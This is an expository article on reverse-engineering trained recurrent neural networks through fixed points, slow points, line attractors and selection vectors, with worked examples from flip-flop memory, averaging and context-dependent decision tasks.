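# What fixed points, line attractors and dynamical motifs reveal about storage and computation in trained recurrent networks

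## Recurrent networks, fixed points and the proposed split between storage and transformation

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own activity back into itself. Engineers have trained such networks to recognize speech and to judge the sentiment of a text, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, until the network produces the right outputs, but even knowing every weight does not explain how it produces them. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) proposed treating a trained network as a dynamical system, a set of variables with a rule for how they change, and looking for states where the variables stop changing or almost stop. Much of what researchers now believe about memory and computation in these networks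 is based on that method.

### One state for two jobs

The whole behaviour of a recurrent network follows from one update:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the network's state, a vector of all unit activities at that step, and F is the function that the trained weights define. A second function computes the output from h(t). Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define a state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine what happens next without the full history. A feedforward network has no state in this sense, because its output depends only on the present input.

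Anything the network retains from earlier inputs must therefore be stored in h. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, distinguish long-term memory in the weights from short-term memory in persistent activity. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, only persistent activity can store what happened ten steps ago. But the network also uses h for computation. The update that combines old and new information and the readout that produces an action both operate on this same vector, so any change that advances a calculation may disturb a memory.

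Storage means keeping information about an input after the input has ended. For example, if a light flashes red at step 3, the network's state at step 20 still differs from what it would have been if the light had flashed green. Transformation means turning stored or incoming information into a different quantity, such as adding a stored 3 to an incoming 5 to get 8. The word "computation" is too broad to mean only transformation. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, use it for any mapping from inputs to outputs that serves a goal, and they count memory among the goals.

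There is some reason to expect storage and transformation to interfere with each other. Most interesting transformations, such as choosing between two options, need nonlinearity, and *Reservoir Computing Beyond Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off* contains a short argument that nonlinearity degrades memory in any system driven by a signal. Over n steps in a linear network, the recurrent weights multiply a small change to the state n times. In a nonlinear network, the result is that same product multiplied again by the slopes of the activation function at the states along the way. The second quantity can be computed from the first, so it cannot carry more information about the original change. It can carry just as much, though, because multiplication by any nonzero slope can be undone. Information is therefore lost only where units saturate or where noise obscures what remains.

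### Searching for fixed and slow points

To search for fixed points, the analyst first holds the input x constant. With this frozen input, F determines each next state from the current state alone. A fixed point is a state h\* that the update leaves unchanged: h\* = F(h\*, x). Fixed points may move, vanish or multiply when x changes, so the choice of frozen input matters.

For tasks with brief input pulses, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero because they were interested in the long gaps between pulses. They could not do this for a 200-unit network that they had trained to produce sine waves, because a constant input specified which of 51 frequencies to produce. They instead held the input at each of the 51 values and found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. None of these points existed without the input. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*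 uses the blank input between events to analyse a network that receives odours and rewards. Either event should change what the network has inferred about its situation, so only the blank input could leave its state fixed. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* treats the periods with and without a cue as separate systems.

Running a network forward until it settles finds only attractors, which are sets of states that draw in nearby states. Running it backward finds points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddle points, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Saddles matter because one with a single repelling direction can gather states from a large region and send them to one of two attractors. The odour-and-reward analysis ran its network forward from 20 seeds, so it would have missed any saddles the network had.

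Sussillo and Barak's way round this is to minimize a quantity that is zero at every kind of fixed point:

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

The function q is half the squared length of the step the network would take from h. They worked with continuous-time networks, where q is half the squared speed, which is the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass. The minimization moves h in a direction that lowers q, which need not be the direction the network would move.

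A two-variable system from their paper shows the difference. The first variable, x₁, changes at the rate (1 − x₁²)x₂, and the second, x₂, changes at the rate x₁/2 − x₂. The system has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0). Trajectories that come near the saddle turn away and end at one of the attractors. From the trajectories alone, one could only suspect that something between the attractors was dividing them. Minimizing q from points on those trajectories finds the saddle.

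Because q usually has many local minima, analysts run the minimization many times. They start from states that the network visits while performing its task, reasoning that a fixed point far from all of these states probably plays no part in the task. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) uses 10,000 such states, and *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023) uses 1,024. Using more starting states makes it less likely that a fixed point is missed, but it cannot prove that all of them have been found.

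Then the analyst sets a threshold on q. A computer never returns exactly zero, and some minima are truly above zero. A slow point is a state that the update changes very little, though not zero. Since the step has length √(2q), a threshold translates into a time, at least if the state keeps its speed:

| q | Length of one step | Steps needed to travel a distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 7 |
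| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 71 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00014 | about 7,100 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0000014 | about 710,000 |

The last step is to remove duplicates, because searches from many starting points end at the same place. The software library canns, which automates the whole procedure, by default merges points less than 0.001 apart and keeps the one with the lowest q. *Expressive dynamics models* uses a merging distance of 1. Along a line of slow points, the merging distance determines how many points a figure shows, so their number alone means little.

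### Eigenvalues and time constants

Near a fixed point a complicated network behaves, approximately, like a simple one. Write δ(t) for a small displacement from h\*. With the input still frozen,

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t)

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entries say how much each unit's next activity changes when one unit's present activity changes slightly. A network of 100 units has a 100-by-100 Jacobian at each fixed point.

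The modes of this linear rule are the directions along which it only stretches or shrinks a displacement, each by a factor called its eigenvalue, λ. After n steps, a displacement along a mode has been multiplied by λⁿ, so it dies away if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate as well. A fixed point is stable when |λ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue.

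For a decaying mode, the time constant is the number of steps in which a disturbance falls to about 37 percent of its size:

time constant = −1 / ln|λ|

An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a time constant of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5 and 0.99 gives 99.5. Over a 50-step trial, a mode with eigenvalue 0.9 retains about half a percent of a disturbance, and a mode with eigenvalue 0.99 retains 60 percent. With an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the disturbance does not decay. This is the case along a line attractor, a line of fixed or slow points that attracts from the sides and lets the state rest anywhere along it. A ring attractor is a line of this kind that closes on itself. Either can hold a graded quantity, such as an amount of evidence or a compass heading, as a position.

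Time constants describe how a disturbance eventually fades, but not always how it first develops. If the modes are not perpendicular to one another, a disturbance can grow before it shrinks, even when every eigenvalue is below 1. Khona and Fiete mention networks dominated by inhibition whose only attractor is zero activity, but which first move further from it after a push. The eigenvalues alone, without the directions of the modes, do not show whether this initial growth can occur.

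### How far the linear picture can be trusted

Part of the method rests on the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) cite in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. The theorem applies to hyperbolic fixed points, where every mode grows or shrinks because no eigenvalue has magnitude 1. In some neighbourhood of such a point, the nonlinear network and its linear approximation behave in qualitatively the same way, so states that approach or leave the point in one do the same in the other. The theorem does not give the size of this neighbourhood.

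The theorem also does not cover perfect line attractors, the structure most often proposed for graded memory, because they have an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the line. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the problem with such non-hyperbolic points and add that it has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice. They also raise two practical difficulties. When a network has many fixed points, the search does not identify which one to linearize around for a given state. Small errors also accumulate, so a linear simulation run over many steps diverges from the real network. For the standard method, they had to predict one step at a time, restarting from the true state at each step.

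At a slow point there is a further complication, because the network has not stopped. The step left over at the slow point h_s stays in the equation:

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t) + c, with c = F(h_s, x) − h_s

The constant c acts like a small, steady input that makes the state drift. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a pair of equations that have two fixed points when a parameter a is negative. The fixed points merge at a = 0 and disappear when a is positive, but q still has a local minimum where they merged, a "ghost" of the lost fixed point. Near this minimum, the state moves quickly onto a line and then slowly along it, with both variables changing at the rate −a/2. Trajectories from a wide area converge on this slow region and pass through it.

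Sussillo and Barak found the constant term c negligible in their trained networks over the time the tasks took. In other networks, whether it is negligible depends on the mode. Along a mode with eigenvalue 0.9, drift displaces the state by at most 10 times c's component along that mode. At 0.99 the limit is 100 times, and at 1 there is no limit because the displacement grows by the same amount at every step. With q = 0.0001, c has length 0.014, so the state could end up displaced by 1.4 along a mode at 0.99. Drift can therefore displace the state most along long-lived modes, which a network would use for memory.

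Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics*, criticize the use of slow points more strongly. They object that analysts choose the thresholds subjectively and that linear approximations hold locally around fixed points but not around slow points. Even around a hyperbolic fixed point, the region where the approximation holds cannot contain a second isolated fixed point or a closed orbit. They prefer to fit a slow manifold, a low-dimensional surface that the state quickly reaches and then moves along slowly, together with a nonlinear equation for the motion on it. In their view, a set of slow points that others have called a line attractor may be such a surface, attached to an ordinary stable fixed point.

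The threshold for accepting a state as a fixed point varies widely between papers. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* accepts a state as a fixed point when q is below 0.0001, and as a slow point when q is below 0.01. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) requires a value below 10⁻¹⁰. *JEDI* (2026), a method for inferring dynamics from recorded activity, uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a trained network and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. These thresholds are not directly comparable, because some definitions of q omit the factor of one half, some measure speed per unit of time and others per step, and a larger network has a larger q when each unit moves at the same rate.

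Sussillo and Barak still had reasons for using slow points. Few realistic tasks call for infinite memory, so a trained network may form a slow point that holds a memory only as long as the task requires. Noise may make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed point. Slow points can also funnel trajectories, as fixed points do. Finally, neither trained networks nor brains are built exactly, so a method that recognized only perfect structures would miss the approximate ones they contain.

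If a slow point is good enough because it outlasts the task, then the length of the task should set the threshold, which would make the choice less arbitrary. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* takes a similar approach, keeping points that are slow on the timescale of its task.

The objection to linearizing is stronger. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than both the drift that remains at the slow point and the curvature term of F. This limits the approximation to a ring-shaped region around the slow point, far enough out for the linear term to exceed the drift and close enough in for it to exceed the curvature term. Along a direction in which displacements barely change, the linear term is close to zero and the drift is larger. Linearization around a slow point is therefore most reliable for directions in which displacements decay fast,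 and running the full network is a better way to determine what happens along the slow direction.

### Attractors store, transients transform

Under the proposed interpretation, a network stores information by settling into one of several attracting states, or at one position along a line of them. It would transform information during transients, the paths its state follows before settling.

The storage half of the proposed split goes back to early models of associative memory. John Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) describes a memory as a flow of the network's state, in which a network started with a large enough part of a stored pattern moves to the whole pattern. In Khona and Fiete's modern version, a system with several stationary attractors tends to remain in whichever one it is placed in, and its persistent activity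 is a short-term memory of the input that put it there. Attractors are useful for storage because they correct errors caused by noise. Separate point attractors keep erasing small errors, while a line or surface of attractors corrects only the errors perpendicular to it. Errors along the line or surface accumulate, with a variance that grows in proportion to elapsed time.

The other half of the split comes from researchers who thought attractors had been given too large a role in explaining computation. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024), in *Biological computations*, trace the older, attractor-based view through Turing, Hebb and Hopfield to Hirsch and Baird, who identified computation itself with a passage through a sequence of attractors. They object that a system resting in an attractor stops responding. They describe a cell-surface receptor with two stable states. A pulse of growth factor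 switches it on, it stays on after the pulse ends, and further pulses change nothing. In simulations, a migrating cell that used this mechanism locked onto the direction of the first signal unless later signals were about seven times stronger.

*Transient Cognitive Dynamics, Metastability, and Decision Making* offers an alternative in which the state can move reproducibly along a chain of saddles, lingering near each one. Koch and colleagues favour ghosts instead, because they doubt that such chains survive moderate noise, which can knock the state off course at a saddle.

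The rule therefore combines two partly conflicting traditions, and neither proved it. The ghosts described by Koch and colleagues contradict it, since in their account of the receptor a ghost holds the memory of the last signal only temporarily, which makes it a transient that stores information. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) reports a similar effect in Hopfield's class of models, where the state can pass close to a stored pattern, and so recall it, after the stable attractor for that pattern has disappeared. Memory can also be held without the network's state coming to rest, as in *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020), where the amplitude of a decaying oscillation stores it.

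Attractors can also transform inputs. If several different inputs all fall into the same attractor, the network has classified them, which is a transformation. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* lists stored memories, solutions to optimization problems and waypoints among the things that fixed points can represent. The sine-wave network's input stays on and keeps specifying the frequency, so the network does not need to store it. The fixed point in the middle of each oscillation has two growing modes that rotate at close to the output frequency, while the state circles at a distance and never comes to rest. The state's path is a limit cycle, an isolated loop that it returns to after a small push. This limit cycle is an attractor, and it generates the output.

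If storage means keeping information after an input has gone, whatever structure keeps it, then whether attractors store information has to be checked in each network. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) comes close to making the rule true by definition, because it ties the concept of long-term memory to that of an attractor under constant input. That may be convenient for studying training, but it leaves no way to test the rule.

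### Four questions for a trained network

Before analysing a network to find out what it stores, researchers need to establish what information the task requires it to keep. If an input stays on until the response is due, the network does not need to store it, however many attractors it has. A task that depends on the order of two past events requires the network to store more information than a task that depends only on whether both occurred.

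A network that has to report the larger of two numbers can store the first number and compare it with the second later, or it can convert the first number into a prepared response and store that. Both strategies give correct answers, but the second does part of the transformation before the delay begins, so the network's state during the delay represents the prepared response instead of the number.

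An analysis should report any saddles and closed loops it finds, along with the attractors. It should also state the frozen input and the threshold, because both determine which structures it can find.

Most interpretations depend on the last question, which is what evidence ties a structure to a function. Eigenvalues show how long a disturbance lasts in a given direction but not what that direction represents. To investigate this, an analyst can train a separate decoder to predict a variable, such as the first number, from the network's state. Success proves that the information is present but not that the network uses it, because a good decoder can detect information that doesn't affect the network's output.

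Perturbing a network comes closer to showing what causes its behavior. The analyst changes the network's state or an input and observes how the state then evolves. Sussillo and Barak did this in a three-bit memory network by gradually changing the size of one input pulse. Khona and Fiete expect an attractor to pull a displaced state back quickly, but they warn that a quick return and states confined to a few dimensions are not enough to establish that a network has one, because a simple set of inputs or a feedforward projection from elsewhere could produce both. Their decisive test is whether the same set of states persists over time and across conditions, including after the informative input has ended.

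In a lesion experiment, researchers remove part of the network, such as a group of units, some connections or one direction of the state, and measure which ability suffers. If accuracy falls sharply on answers given after a delay but not on immediate answers, the removed part probably served storage. If the network still retains the inputs but combines them wrongly, the part probably served transformation. If both abilities fail, the lesion may have been too crude to separate them, or one structure may have been doing both jobs. A natural next experiment is a finer perturbation along single directions of the state.

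## A three-bit memory and a running average

A single unit that feeds its activity back into itself can already remember something. Its update is

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t))

where h is the unit's activity, u is the input and tanh is an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. With the input frozen at zero, there are three fixed points: 0, about +0.958 and about −0.958. The Jacobian of a one-unit network is a single number, the slope of the update, and at a fixed point it equals 2(1 − h²). At 0 the slope is 2, so a small displacement doubles at each step. At the outer points it is about 0.17, so a small displacement loses 83 percent of its size at each step. These two attractors can hold one bit. The unstable point at 0 separates them, because every positive state ends at the upper attractor and every negative state at the lower one.

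Suppose the unit rests at +0.958 and receives a negative pulse that lasts one step:

| Step | After a pulse of −1.5 | After a pulse of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the pulse) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.39 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.66 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.86 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.57 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.81 |
| 6 | 0.96 | −0.93 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.95 |
| 8 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

Only the stronger pulse flips the memory. The threshold is about −1.915, the pulse that cancels the feedback of 2 × 0.958. In the successful run, the unit stores a bit at step 0, then is in transition until about step 8, when its activity has stopped changing and it stores a bit again. The pulse only carries the state across 0, and the unit's own dynamics then move it to the other stable value. The activity roughly doubles at each step at first, as the slope of 2 predicts, and then settles.

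Even here, the transient briefly retains a trace of the failed pulse. A second pulse of −1.5 flips the bit if it comes one or two steps after the first, but not three.

If the input stayed at −1.5 instead of ending after one step, the upper fixed point would not exist and the state would settle near −1. Fixed points found at zero input therefore describe how the state evolves after a pulse, but not always how it evolves during one.

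### Eight memories and the routes between them

In Sussillo and Barak's three-bit flip-flop task, a network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally delivers a pulse of +1 or −1. Each output has to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The network must therefore store three bits, which have eight possible combinations.

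The network has little to work out, but the right response to a pulse depends on what it already holds in memory. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, list the requirements for a two-bit version. Four possible memories and five possible inputs, including no pulse, give 20 cases, and the memory has to change in eight of them. With three bits and at most one pulse at a time, there are 56 cases and 24 changes.

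Sussillo and Barak used a network of 1,000 randomly connected units. Training changed only the output weights, but this reshaped the network's dynamics because the outputs fed back into it. They drove the network through all 24 changes, searched for fixed points starting from 600 of the states it visited, and found 26. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and lay roughly at the corners of a cube. Sixteen were saddles with a single growing direction. The other two had four growing directions each, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for them.

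A saddle with one growing direction draws states in and then sends each toward one of two memories. The states that flow exactly into the saddle form a surface that separates the states that end at one attractor from those that end at the other, as the point 0 does in the one-unit network. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) checked this directly in a different kind of network, mapping slices through the regions that drain to each attractor and finding the saddles exactly on the borders.

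To test whether their network used a saddle in this way, Sussillo and Barak raised the size of the pulse that changes the memory from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) in small steps from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until it crossed over and settled at the new memory. This is good evidence that the network used a saddle for that change. For the other changes, the argument rests on the layout of the saddles and on where the state goes when started beside them. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak contrast this with networks designed to store eight patterns, which have no such extra saddles.

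A list of saddles still does not show whether a given pulse will succeed, because a pulse can cross the border far from any of them. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) trained a separate network to compute a quantity that is zero only on the border. In a three-unit network with two bits of memory, a push aimed using knowledge of the border succeeded where a push of the same size aimed straight at the desired memory failed. A plot of the directions with the most variance may also leave out the directions in which the switch happens. Ceni and colleagues found that their network's state moved in a few dimensions most of the time and used additional ones only while switching.

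This network fits the rule that attractors store information and transients transform it well. The eight stable fixed points hold the three bits after the pulses end, and the memory changes as the state moves between them. The other 18 fixed points store nothing, because any noise makes the state leave them. The eight memories can be distinguished from the rest of the 26 fixed points by their eigenvalues, which show whether a point is stable.

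### Storing two numbers and averaging them

Sussillo and Barak also trained a 100-unit network to calculate with stored values. It received pulses of random size between −1 and 1, 5 to 30 seconds apart, and had to output the average of the last two. A second input marked when each pulse arrived.

I1 is the latest pulse value and I0 is the one before it. After pulses of 0.6 and then −0.2, I0 is 0.6, I1 is −0.2, and the correct output is their average, 0.2. If the next pulse is 0.4, the network has to discard 0.6, move −0.2 from I1 to I0, and put 0.4 in I1, which changes the correct output to 0.1. The network has to store two graded numbers between pulses, which a handful of separate attractors cannot do.

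An engineer might build a plane of attracting fixed points, with one direction for each number. Training produced an approximation of this plane, a two-dimensional surface of slow points with q no greater than 0.0001. At each of these points, two modes barely decayed and the other 98 decayed fast. The search found only two points that counted as fixed. The first attracted the state along both directions of the surface, and the second attracted it along one direction and repelled it along the other.

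When Sussillo and Barak left the network without input for 1,000 seconds, its state drifted slowly along paths organized by these two points. A normal calculation took about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter much. The flip-flop network stores a memory when its state reaches an attractor, but this network would lose both numbers if its state did the same. It keeps them only because the state takes so long to reach the attractor.

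Between pulses, the position on the surface stores I1 and I0. A pulse knocks the state off the surface, and the state returns to it at a new position as the fast modes decay. If the pulse has value u, the pair (I1, I0) has to become (u, I1), a displacement of (u − I1, I1 − I0).

That displacement depends on the numbers already stored, which rules out a linear network with two modes that do not decay. In such a network, a given pulse would always move the state by the same amount along those modes, so it could add a new number to an old one but never replace it. The trained network must therefore respond differently at different places on the surface, or change its dynamics while the pulse is on, as the one-unit network does. Averaging is easier. Sussillo and Barak could read both I1 and I0 from the state with fixed linear weights, so another fixed set of weights can read out their average.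 Once both numbers are stored, the state does not have to move again to produce the output.

To find out how much of the shift linear dynamics could explain, they replaced the network with 2,000 linear systems, one for each slow point, and at every step used the system belonging to the nearest point. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for putting the new value into I1 and 0.074 for moving the old value into I0. The typical errors were therefore about 0.08 and 0.27, and the second is large for pulses between −1 and 1. The full network simulated the one-second pulse, and the linear systems took over only afterwards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the shift happens during the pulse, when the zero-input slow points are least informative.

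There is better evidence that the surface stores the numbers. Sussillo and Barak added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights. The surface stayed in roughly the same place, but q rose at all of its slow points. The main fault in the output was drift, as one would expect if slowness on the surface preserves the numbers. The average squared error still stayed below 0.01. But the noise altered every recurrent connection, so it may also have damaged other things.

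Under this rule, the network stores the numbers between pulses and shifts them during and just after each pulse. The two jobs are less well separated in state space than in time, because the surface that holds the old numbers also influences where the next pulse moves the state, and a position on that surface represents the finished average as much as the two inputs.

### How far the layout recurs

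Both results come from single networks, and another network might solve the same task differently. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the three-bit flip-flop. They trained every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, each from 30 random starting points. One architecture was a plain recurrent network, and the other three were gated, which means they have extra units that control how much of the old state to keep.

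The first of two comparisons between the flip-flop networks was geometric and measured how well a linear transformation could align the activity of two networks that received the same inputs. By this measure, networks with the same architecture or activation function formed clusters.

The second comparison ignored shape and considered only the routes between fixed points. For each network, Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew a graph with one node per fixed point. They started the state a small distance from each point 100 times and recorded how often it ended at each fixed point. The state returns to a stable point after a small displacement, but moves from an unstable point to one of two or more nearby stable points. To compare networks, they ordered the nodes consistently, by the output at each point, and measured the distance between the tables of transition probabilities. The graphs were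 very similar across all architectures. A typical network had eight stable points, joined by saddles with one, two or three unstable directions.

The evidence for this agreement is limited because the method can only compare graphs with equal numbers of nodes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore discarded every network whose number of fixed points differed from the most common one. These were less than 10 percent of the population, but they were the networks most likely to have a different layout.

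A stricter test suggests that trained networks reproduce the memories more reliably than the unstable points between them. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) studied networks with only a few nonlinear units, so that they could calculate the fixed points exactly. For three bits, they expected 27 fixed points, one for every combination of −1, 0 and +1 on the three outputs. Eight of these are the memories, and the other 19 are unstable points between them. The networks that met their standard for success had all eight memories but only about 24 to 41 percent of the expected unstable points, depending on the training method. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall, because a point counted only if it was of the right type and within 0.3 of its expected position. A displaced saddle could still have counted as a match in the graphs used by Maheswaranathan and colleagues.

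Storing more bits seems to leave a network less freedom in its dynamics. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 50 networks on each of several versions of the flip-flop task, with up to 32 bits. As the number of bits grew, the networks' dynamics became more alike, even though their weights became less alike.

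The same structure may recur as much because of training as because of the task. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that, for a simple linear network that recalls one number after a delay, the solution with the smallest weights uses a single persistent mode, and that ordinary training tends toward solutions of this kind. In the earlier *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), Qian and Pehlevan penalized new networks for resembling an ordinary flip-flop network. One resulting network had no fixed points that stabilized any of the eight outputs. Another had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but all eight were unstable. Both kept the three bits in oscillating activity, though their outputs were slightly flawed.

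A network can also be accurate without the usual eight stable fixed points. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, began with ordinary 64-unit networks that had these points, and gradually changed the weights in directions that barely affected the output. Along one such path the eight fixed points disappeared, yet accuracy stayed above 0.999. The state then kept moving between pulses, within one of eight separate regions. Almost all of this movement was in directions orthogonal to the output weights, so the outputs held steady. A flip-flop network therefore needs eight distinguishable sets of states that last from one pulse to the next, and stable fixed points are just one way to provide them, though the most common.

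## Choosing which evidence to add up

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) describes a task in which two macaque monkeys had to ignore half of the evidence they received, whereas the averaging network had to use every number. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving coloured dots for 750 milliseconds. A cue told them whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could require opposite answers under the two cues.

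Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a version of this task. The network receives two streams of random numbers, one for motion and one for colour. The mean of each stream sets the direction and strength of the evidence, and noise makes any single number unreliable. Two more inputs indicate which stream is relevant. When the streams end, the network has to output +1 or −1, depending on the direction of the relevant evidence.

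The network therefore needs to store only a running total of the relevant evidence. It doesn't need to store the cue, which stays on, or the individual numbers, since their sum is enough. It can also discard the irrelevant stream, but only because the task never requires an output about it. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained networks to answer several questions about two noisy quantities at once. These networks kept estimates of both on a two-dimensional surface where the state could rest at any point.

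### A line for each cue

Mante and colleagues recorded from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, one of the regions that make decisions, and found that irrelevant evidence arrived there only slightly weakened. The brain therefore did little to filter it out before that point. Strong motion that a monkey was supposed to ignore changed the activity more than medium-strength motion that it was supposed to use, yet the ignored motion had almost no effect on its choice. The recordings were less clear for colour in one of the two monkeys.

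The trained network reproduced this pattern, so Mante and colleagues looked for its fixed points. They held the cue constant at each of its two settings and set the evidence to zero. Each setting gave a row of fixed points that approximates a line attractor, with a stable point at each end, one for each choice. The two lines never exist at the same time because each depends on a different cue input. At every point on a line, one mode barely decays and all the others decay fast.

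The network state's position along the line represents the running total of the evidence. While evidence arrives, the state moves alongside the line at a distance that reflects the evidence's average strength. When the evidence stops, the state returns to the line.

To see how the network ignores one stream, Mante and colleagues started it at the fixed points and gave it single pulses of motion or colour. A motion pulse at first pushed the state about equally far along the line under either cue. Under the motion cue, the state then moved further in the same direction as it settled. Under the colour cue, it moved back and ended near where it had started. The irrelevant pulse therefore disturbs the stored total at first, but the network's dynamics then undo the disturbance.

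### The selection vector

Linear algebra gives the final effect of a pulse without following each step. Let J be the Jacobian at a point on the line, and let ρ be a vector of length 1 that points along the line. The eigenvalue along the line is 1, so Jρ = ρ, which makes ρ a right eigenvector of J. J also has a left eigenvector for the same eigenvalue, a vector s with

sᵀJ = sᵀ

Suppose a pulse displaces the state by i. After n steps the displacement is Jⁿi, and its dot product with s is

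s · (Jⁿi) = s · i

because multiplying sᵀ by J any number of times gives sᵀ again. This dot product therefore keeps its value while the state settles. Once the other modes have died away, the remaining displacement lies along the line and equals aρ for some number a. If we scale s so that s · ρ = 1, then a = s · i.

In the end, the pulse moves the state along the line by s · i, where s is what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. Inputs at right angles to s have no lasting effect, even if they first push the state far along the line. Mante and colleagues credit the link between line attractors and this vector to Sebastian Seung's 1996 work on how the brain holds the eyes still. They use continuous time, where a mode that does not decay has eigenvalue 0 instead of 1. In a trained network the eigenvalue is only close to 1, so the result is approximate.

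A network with two units is enough to show the mechanism. Let its Jacobian be

J = [[1, c], [0, 0.5]]

where the cue sets c to 0.4 or to 0. The line runs along the first coordinate, so ρ = (1, 0). Solving sᵀJ = sᵀ gives s = (1, 2c). An input A = (0, 1) starts entirely off the line. Its second coordinate halves at each step, and c times that coordinate is added to the first. The total movement along the line is c(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2c, which is 0.8 when c = 0.4 and nothing when c = 0.

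A different input, B = (0.8, −1), has the opposite fate. The table gives the position along the line after a single pulse of each:

| Step | A, c = 0.4 | A, c = 0 | B, c = 0.4 | B, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Final | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The network adds up A but not B when c = 0.4, and B but not A when c = 0. This is a small version of the monkeys' task. When c = 0.4, B lies exactly along the decaying mode, so its effect fades.

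The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5 under both cues, and the line points the same way. From the eigenvalues alone, one can tell that the network can store one number under either cue, but not that it stores a different number under each. Seeing that difference requires the eigenvectors, which show what the network does to its input.

In the trained network, the cue changes the Jacobian without changing any weights. The cue is an extra input that shifts each unit to a different point on its S-shaped response curve. The slope at that point determines how strongly the unit passes on a small change.

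The miniature network also shows why irrelevant evidence remains visible. If B arrives at every step while c = 0.4, the displacement builds up to twice B and stays there until the stream ends. A decoder could therefore read B's strength from the state during that time, even though B adds nothing to the total. If A arrives at every step, each pulse eventually adds another 0.8 to the total.

The network selects evidence as its state settles after a pulse, and the line attractor stores the result, consistent with the rule about attractors and transients. Adding needs no separate structure, because the line attractor holds the old total in place and each new displacement adds to it.

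A network can also select evidence without a line attractor. Mante and colleagues trained another network without internal noise and only on strong evidence, so it had little need to add evidence up. It formed a saddle point between two attractors, and the state quickly left the saddle for one of the choices. Another network had to produce a total that drifted toward one choice over time. It had a single stable point under each cue and a curve of slow points leading to it. In both networks, the left eigenvector of the slowest mode still determined which input counted. The line therefore seems to result from the need to store a graded total, and the selection vector from the need to ignore one stream.

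### Changed inputs or changed dynamics

The final effect of a pulse is s · i, so a cue could alter that effect by changing s or i. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) worked out the possibilities in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*. They trained rats on a similar task with sounds. In each trial, the rats heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed pulses, each from the left or right and at a high or low pitch, and had to judge either which side or which pitch was more common.

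For a given kind of evidence, s · i has to be larger when the evidence is relevant than when it is not. Pagan and colleagues split the difference between the two into

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

where Δ is the change between contexts and a bar marks the average over them. The term with Δi is input modulation, in which the evidence arrives differently. The term with Δs is selection vector modulation, in which the recurrent dynamics treat it differently. They then divided Δi into a part along the line, which they call direct, and a part at right angles to it, which they call indirect. Every network that solves the task in this way, with lines that point in the same direction in both contexts, uses some mixture of the three.

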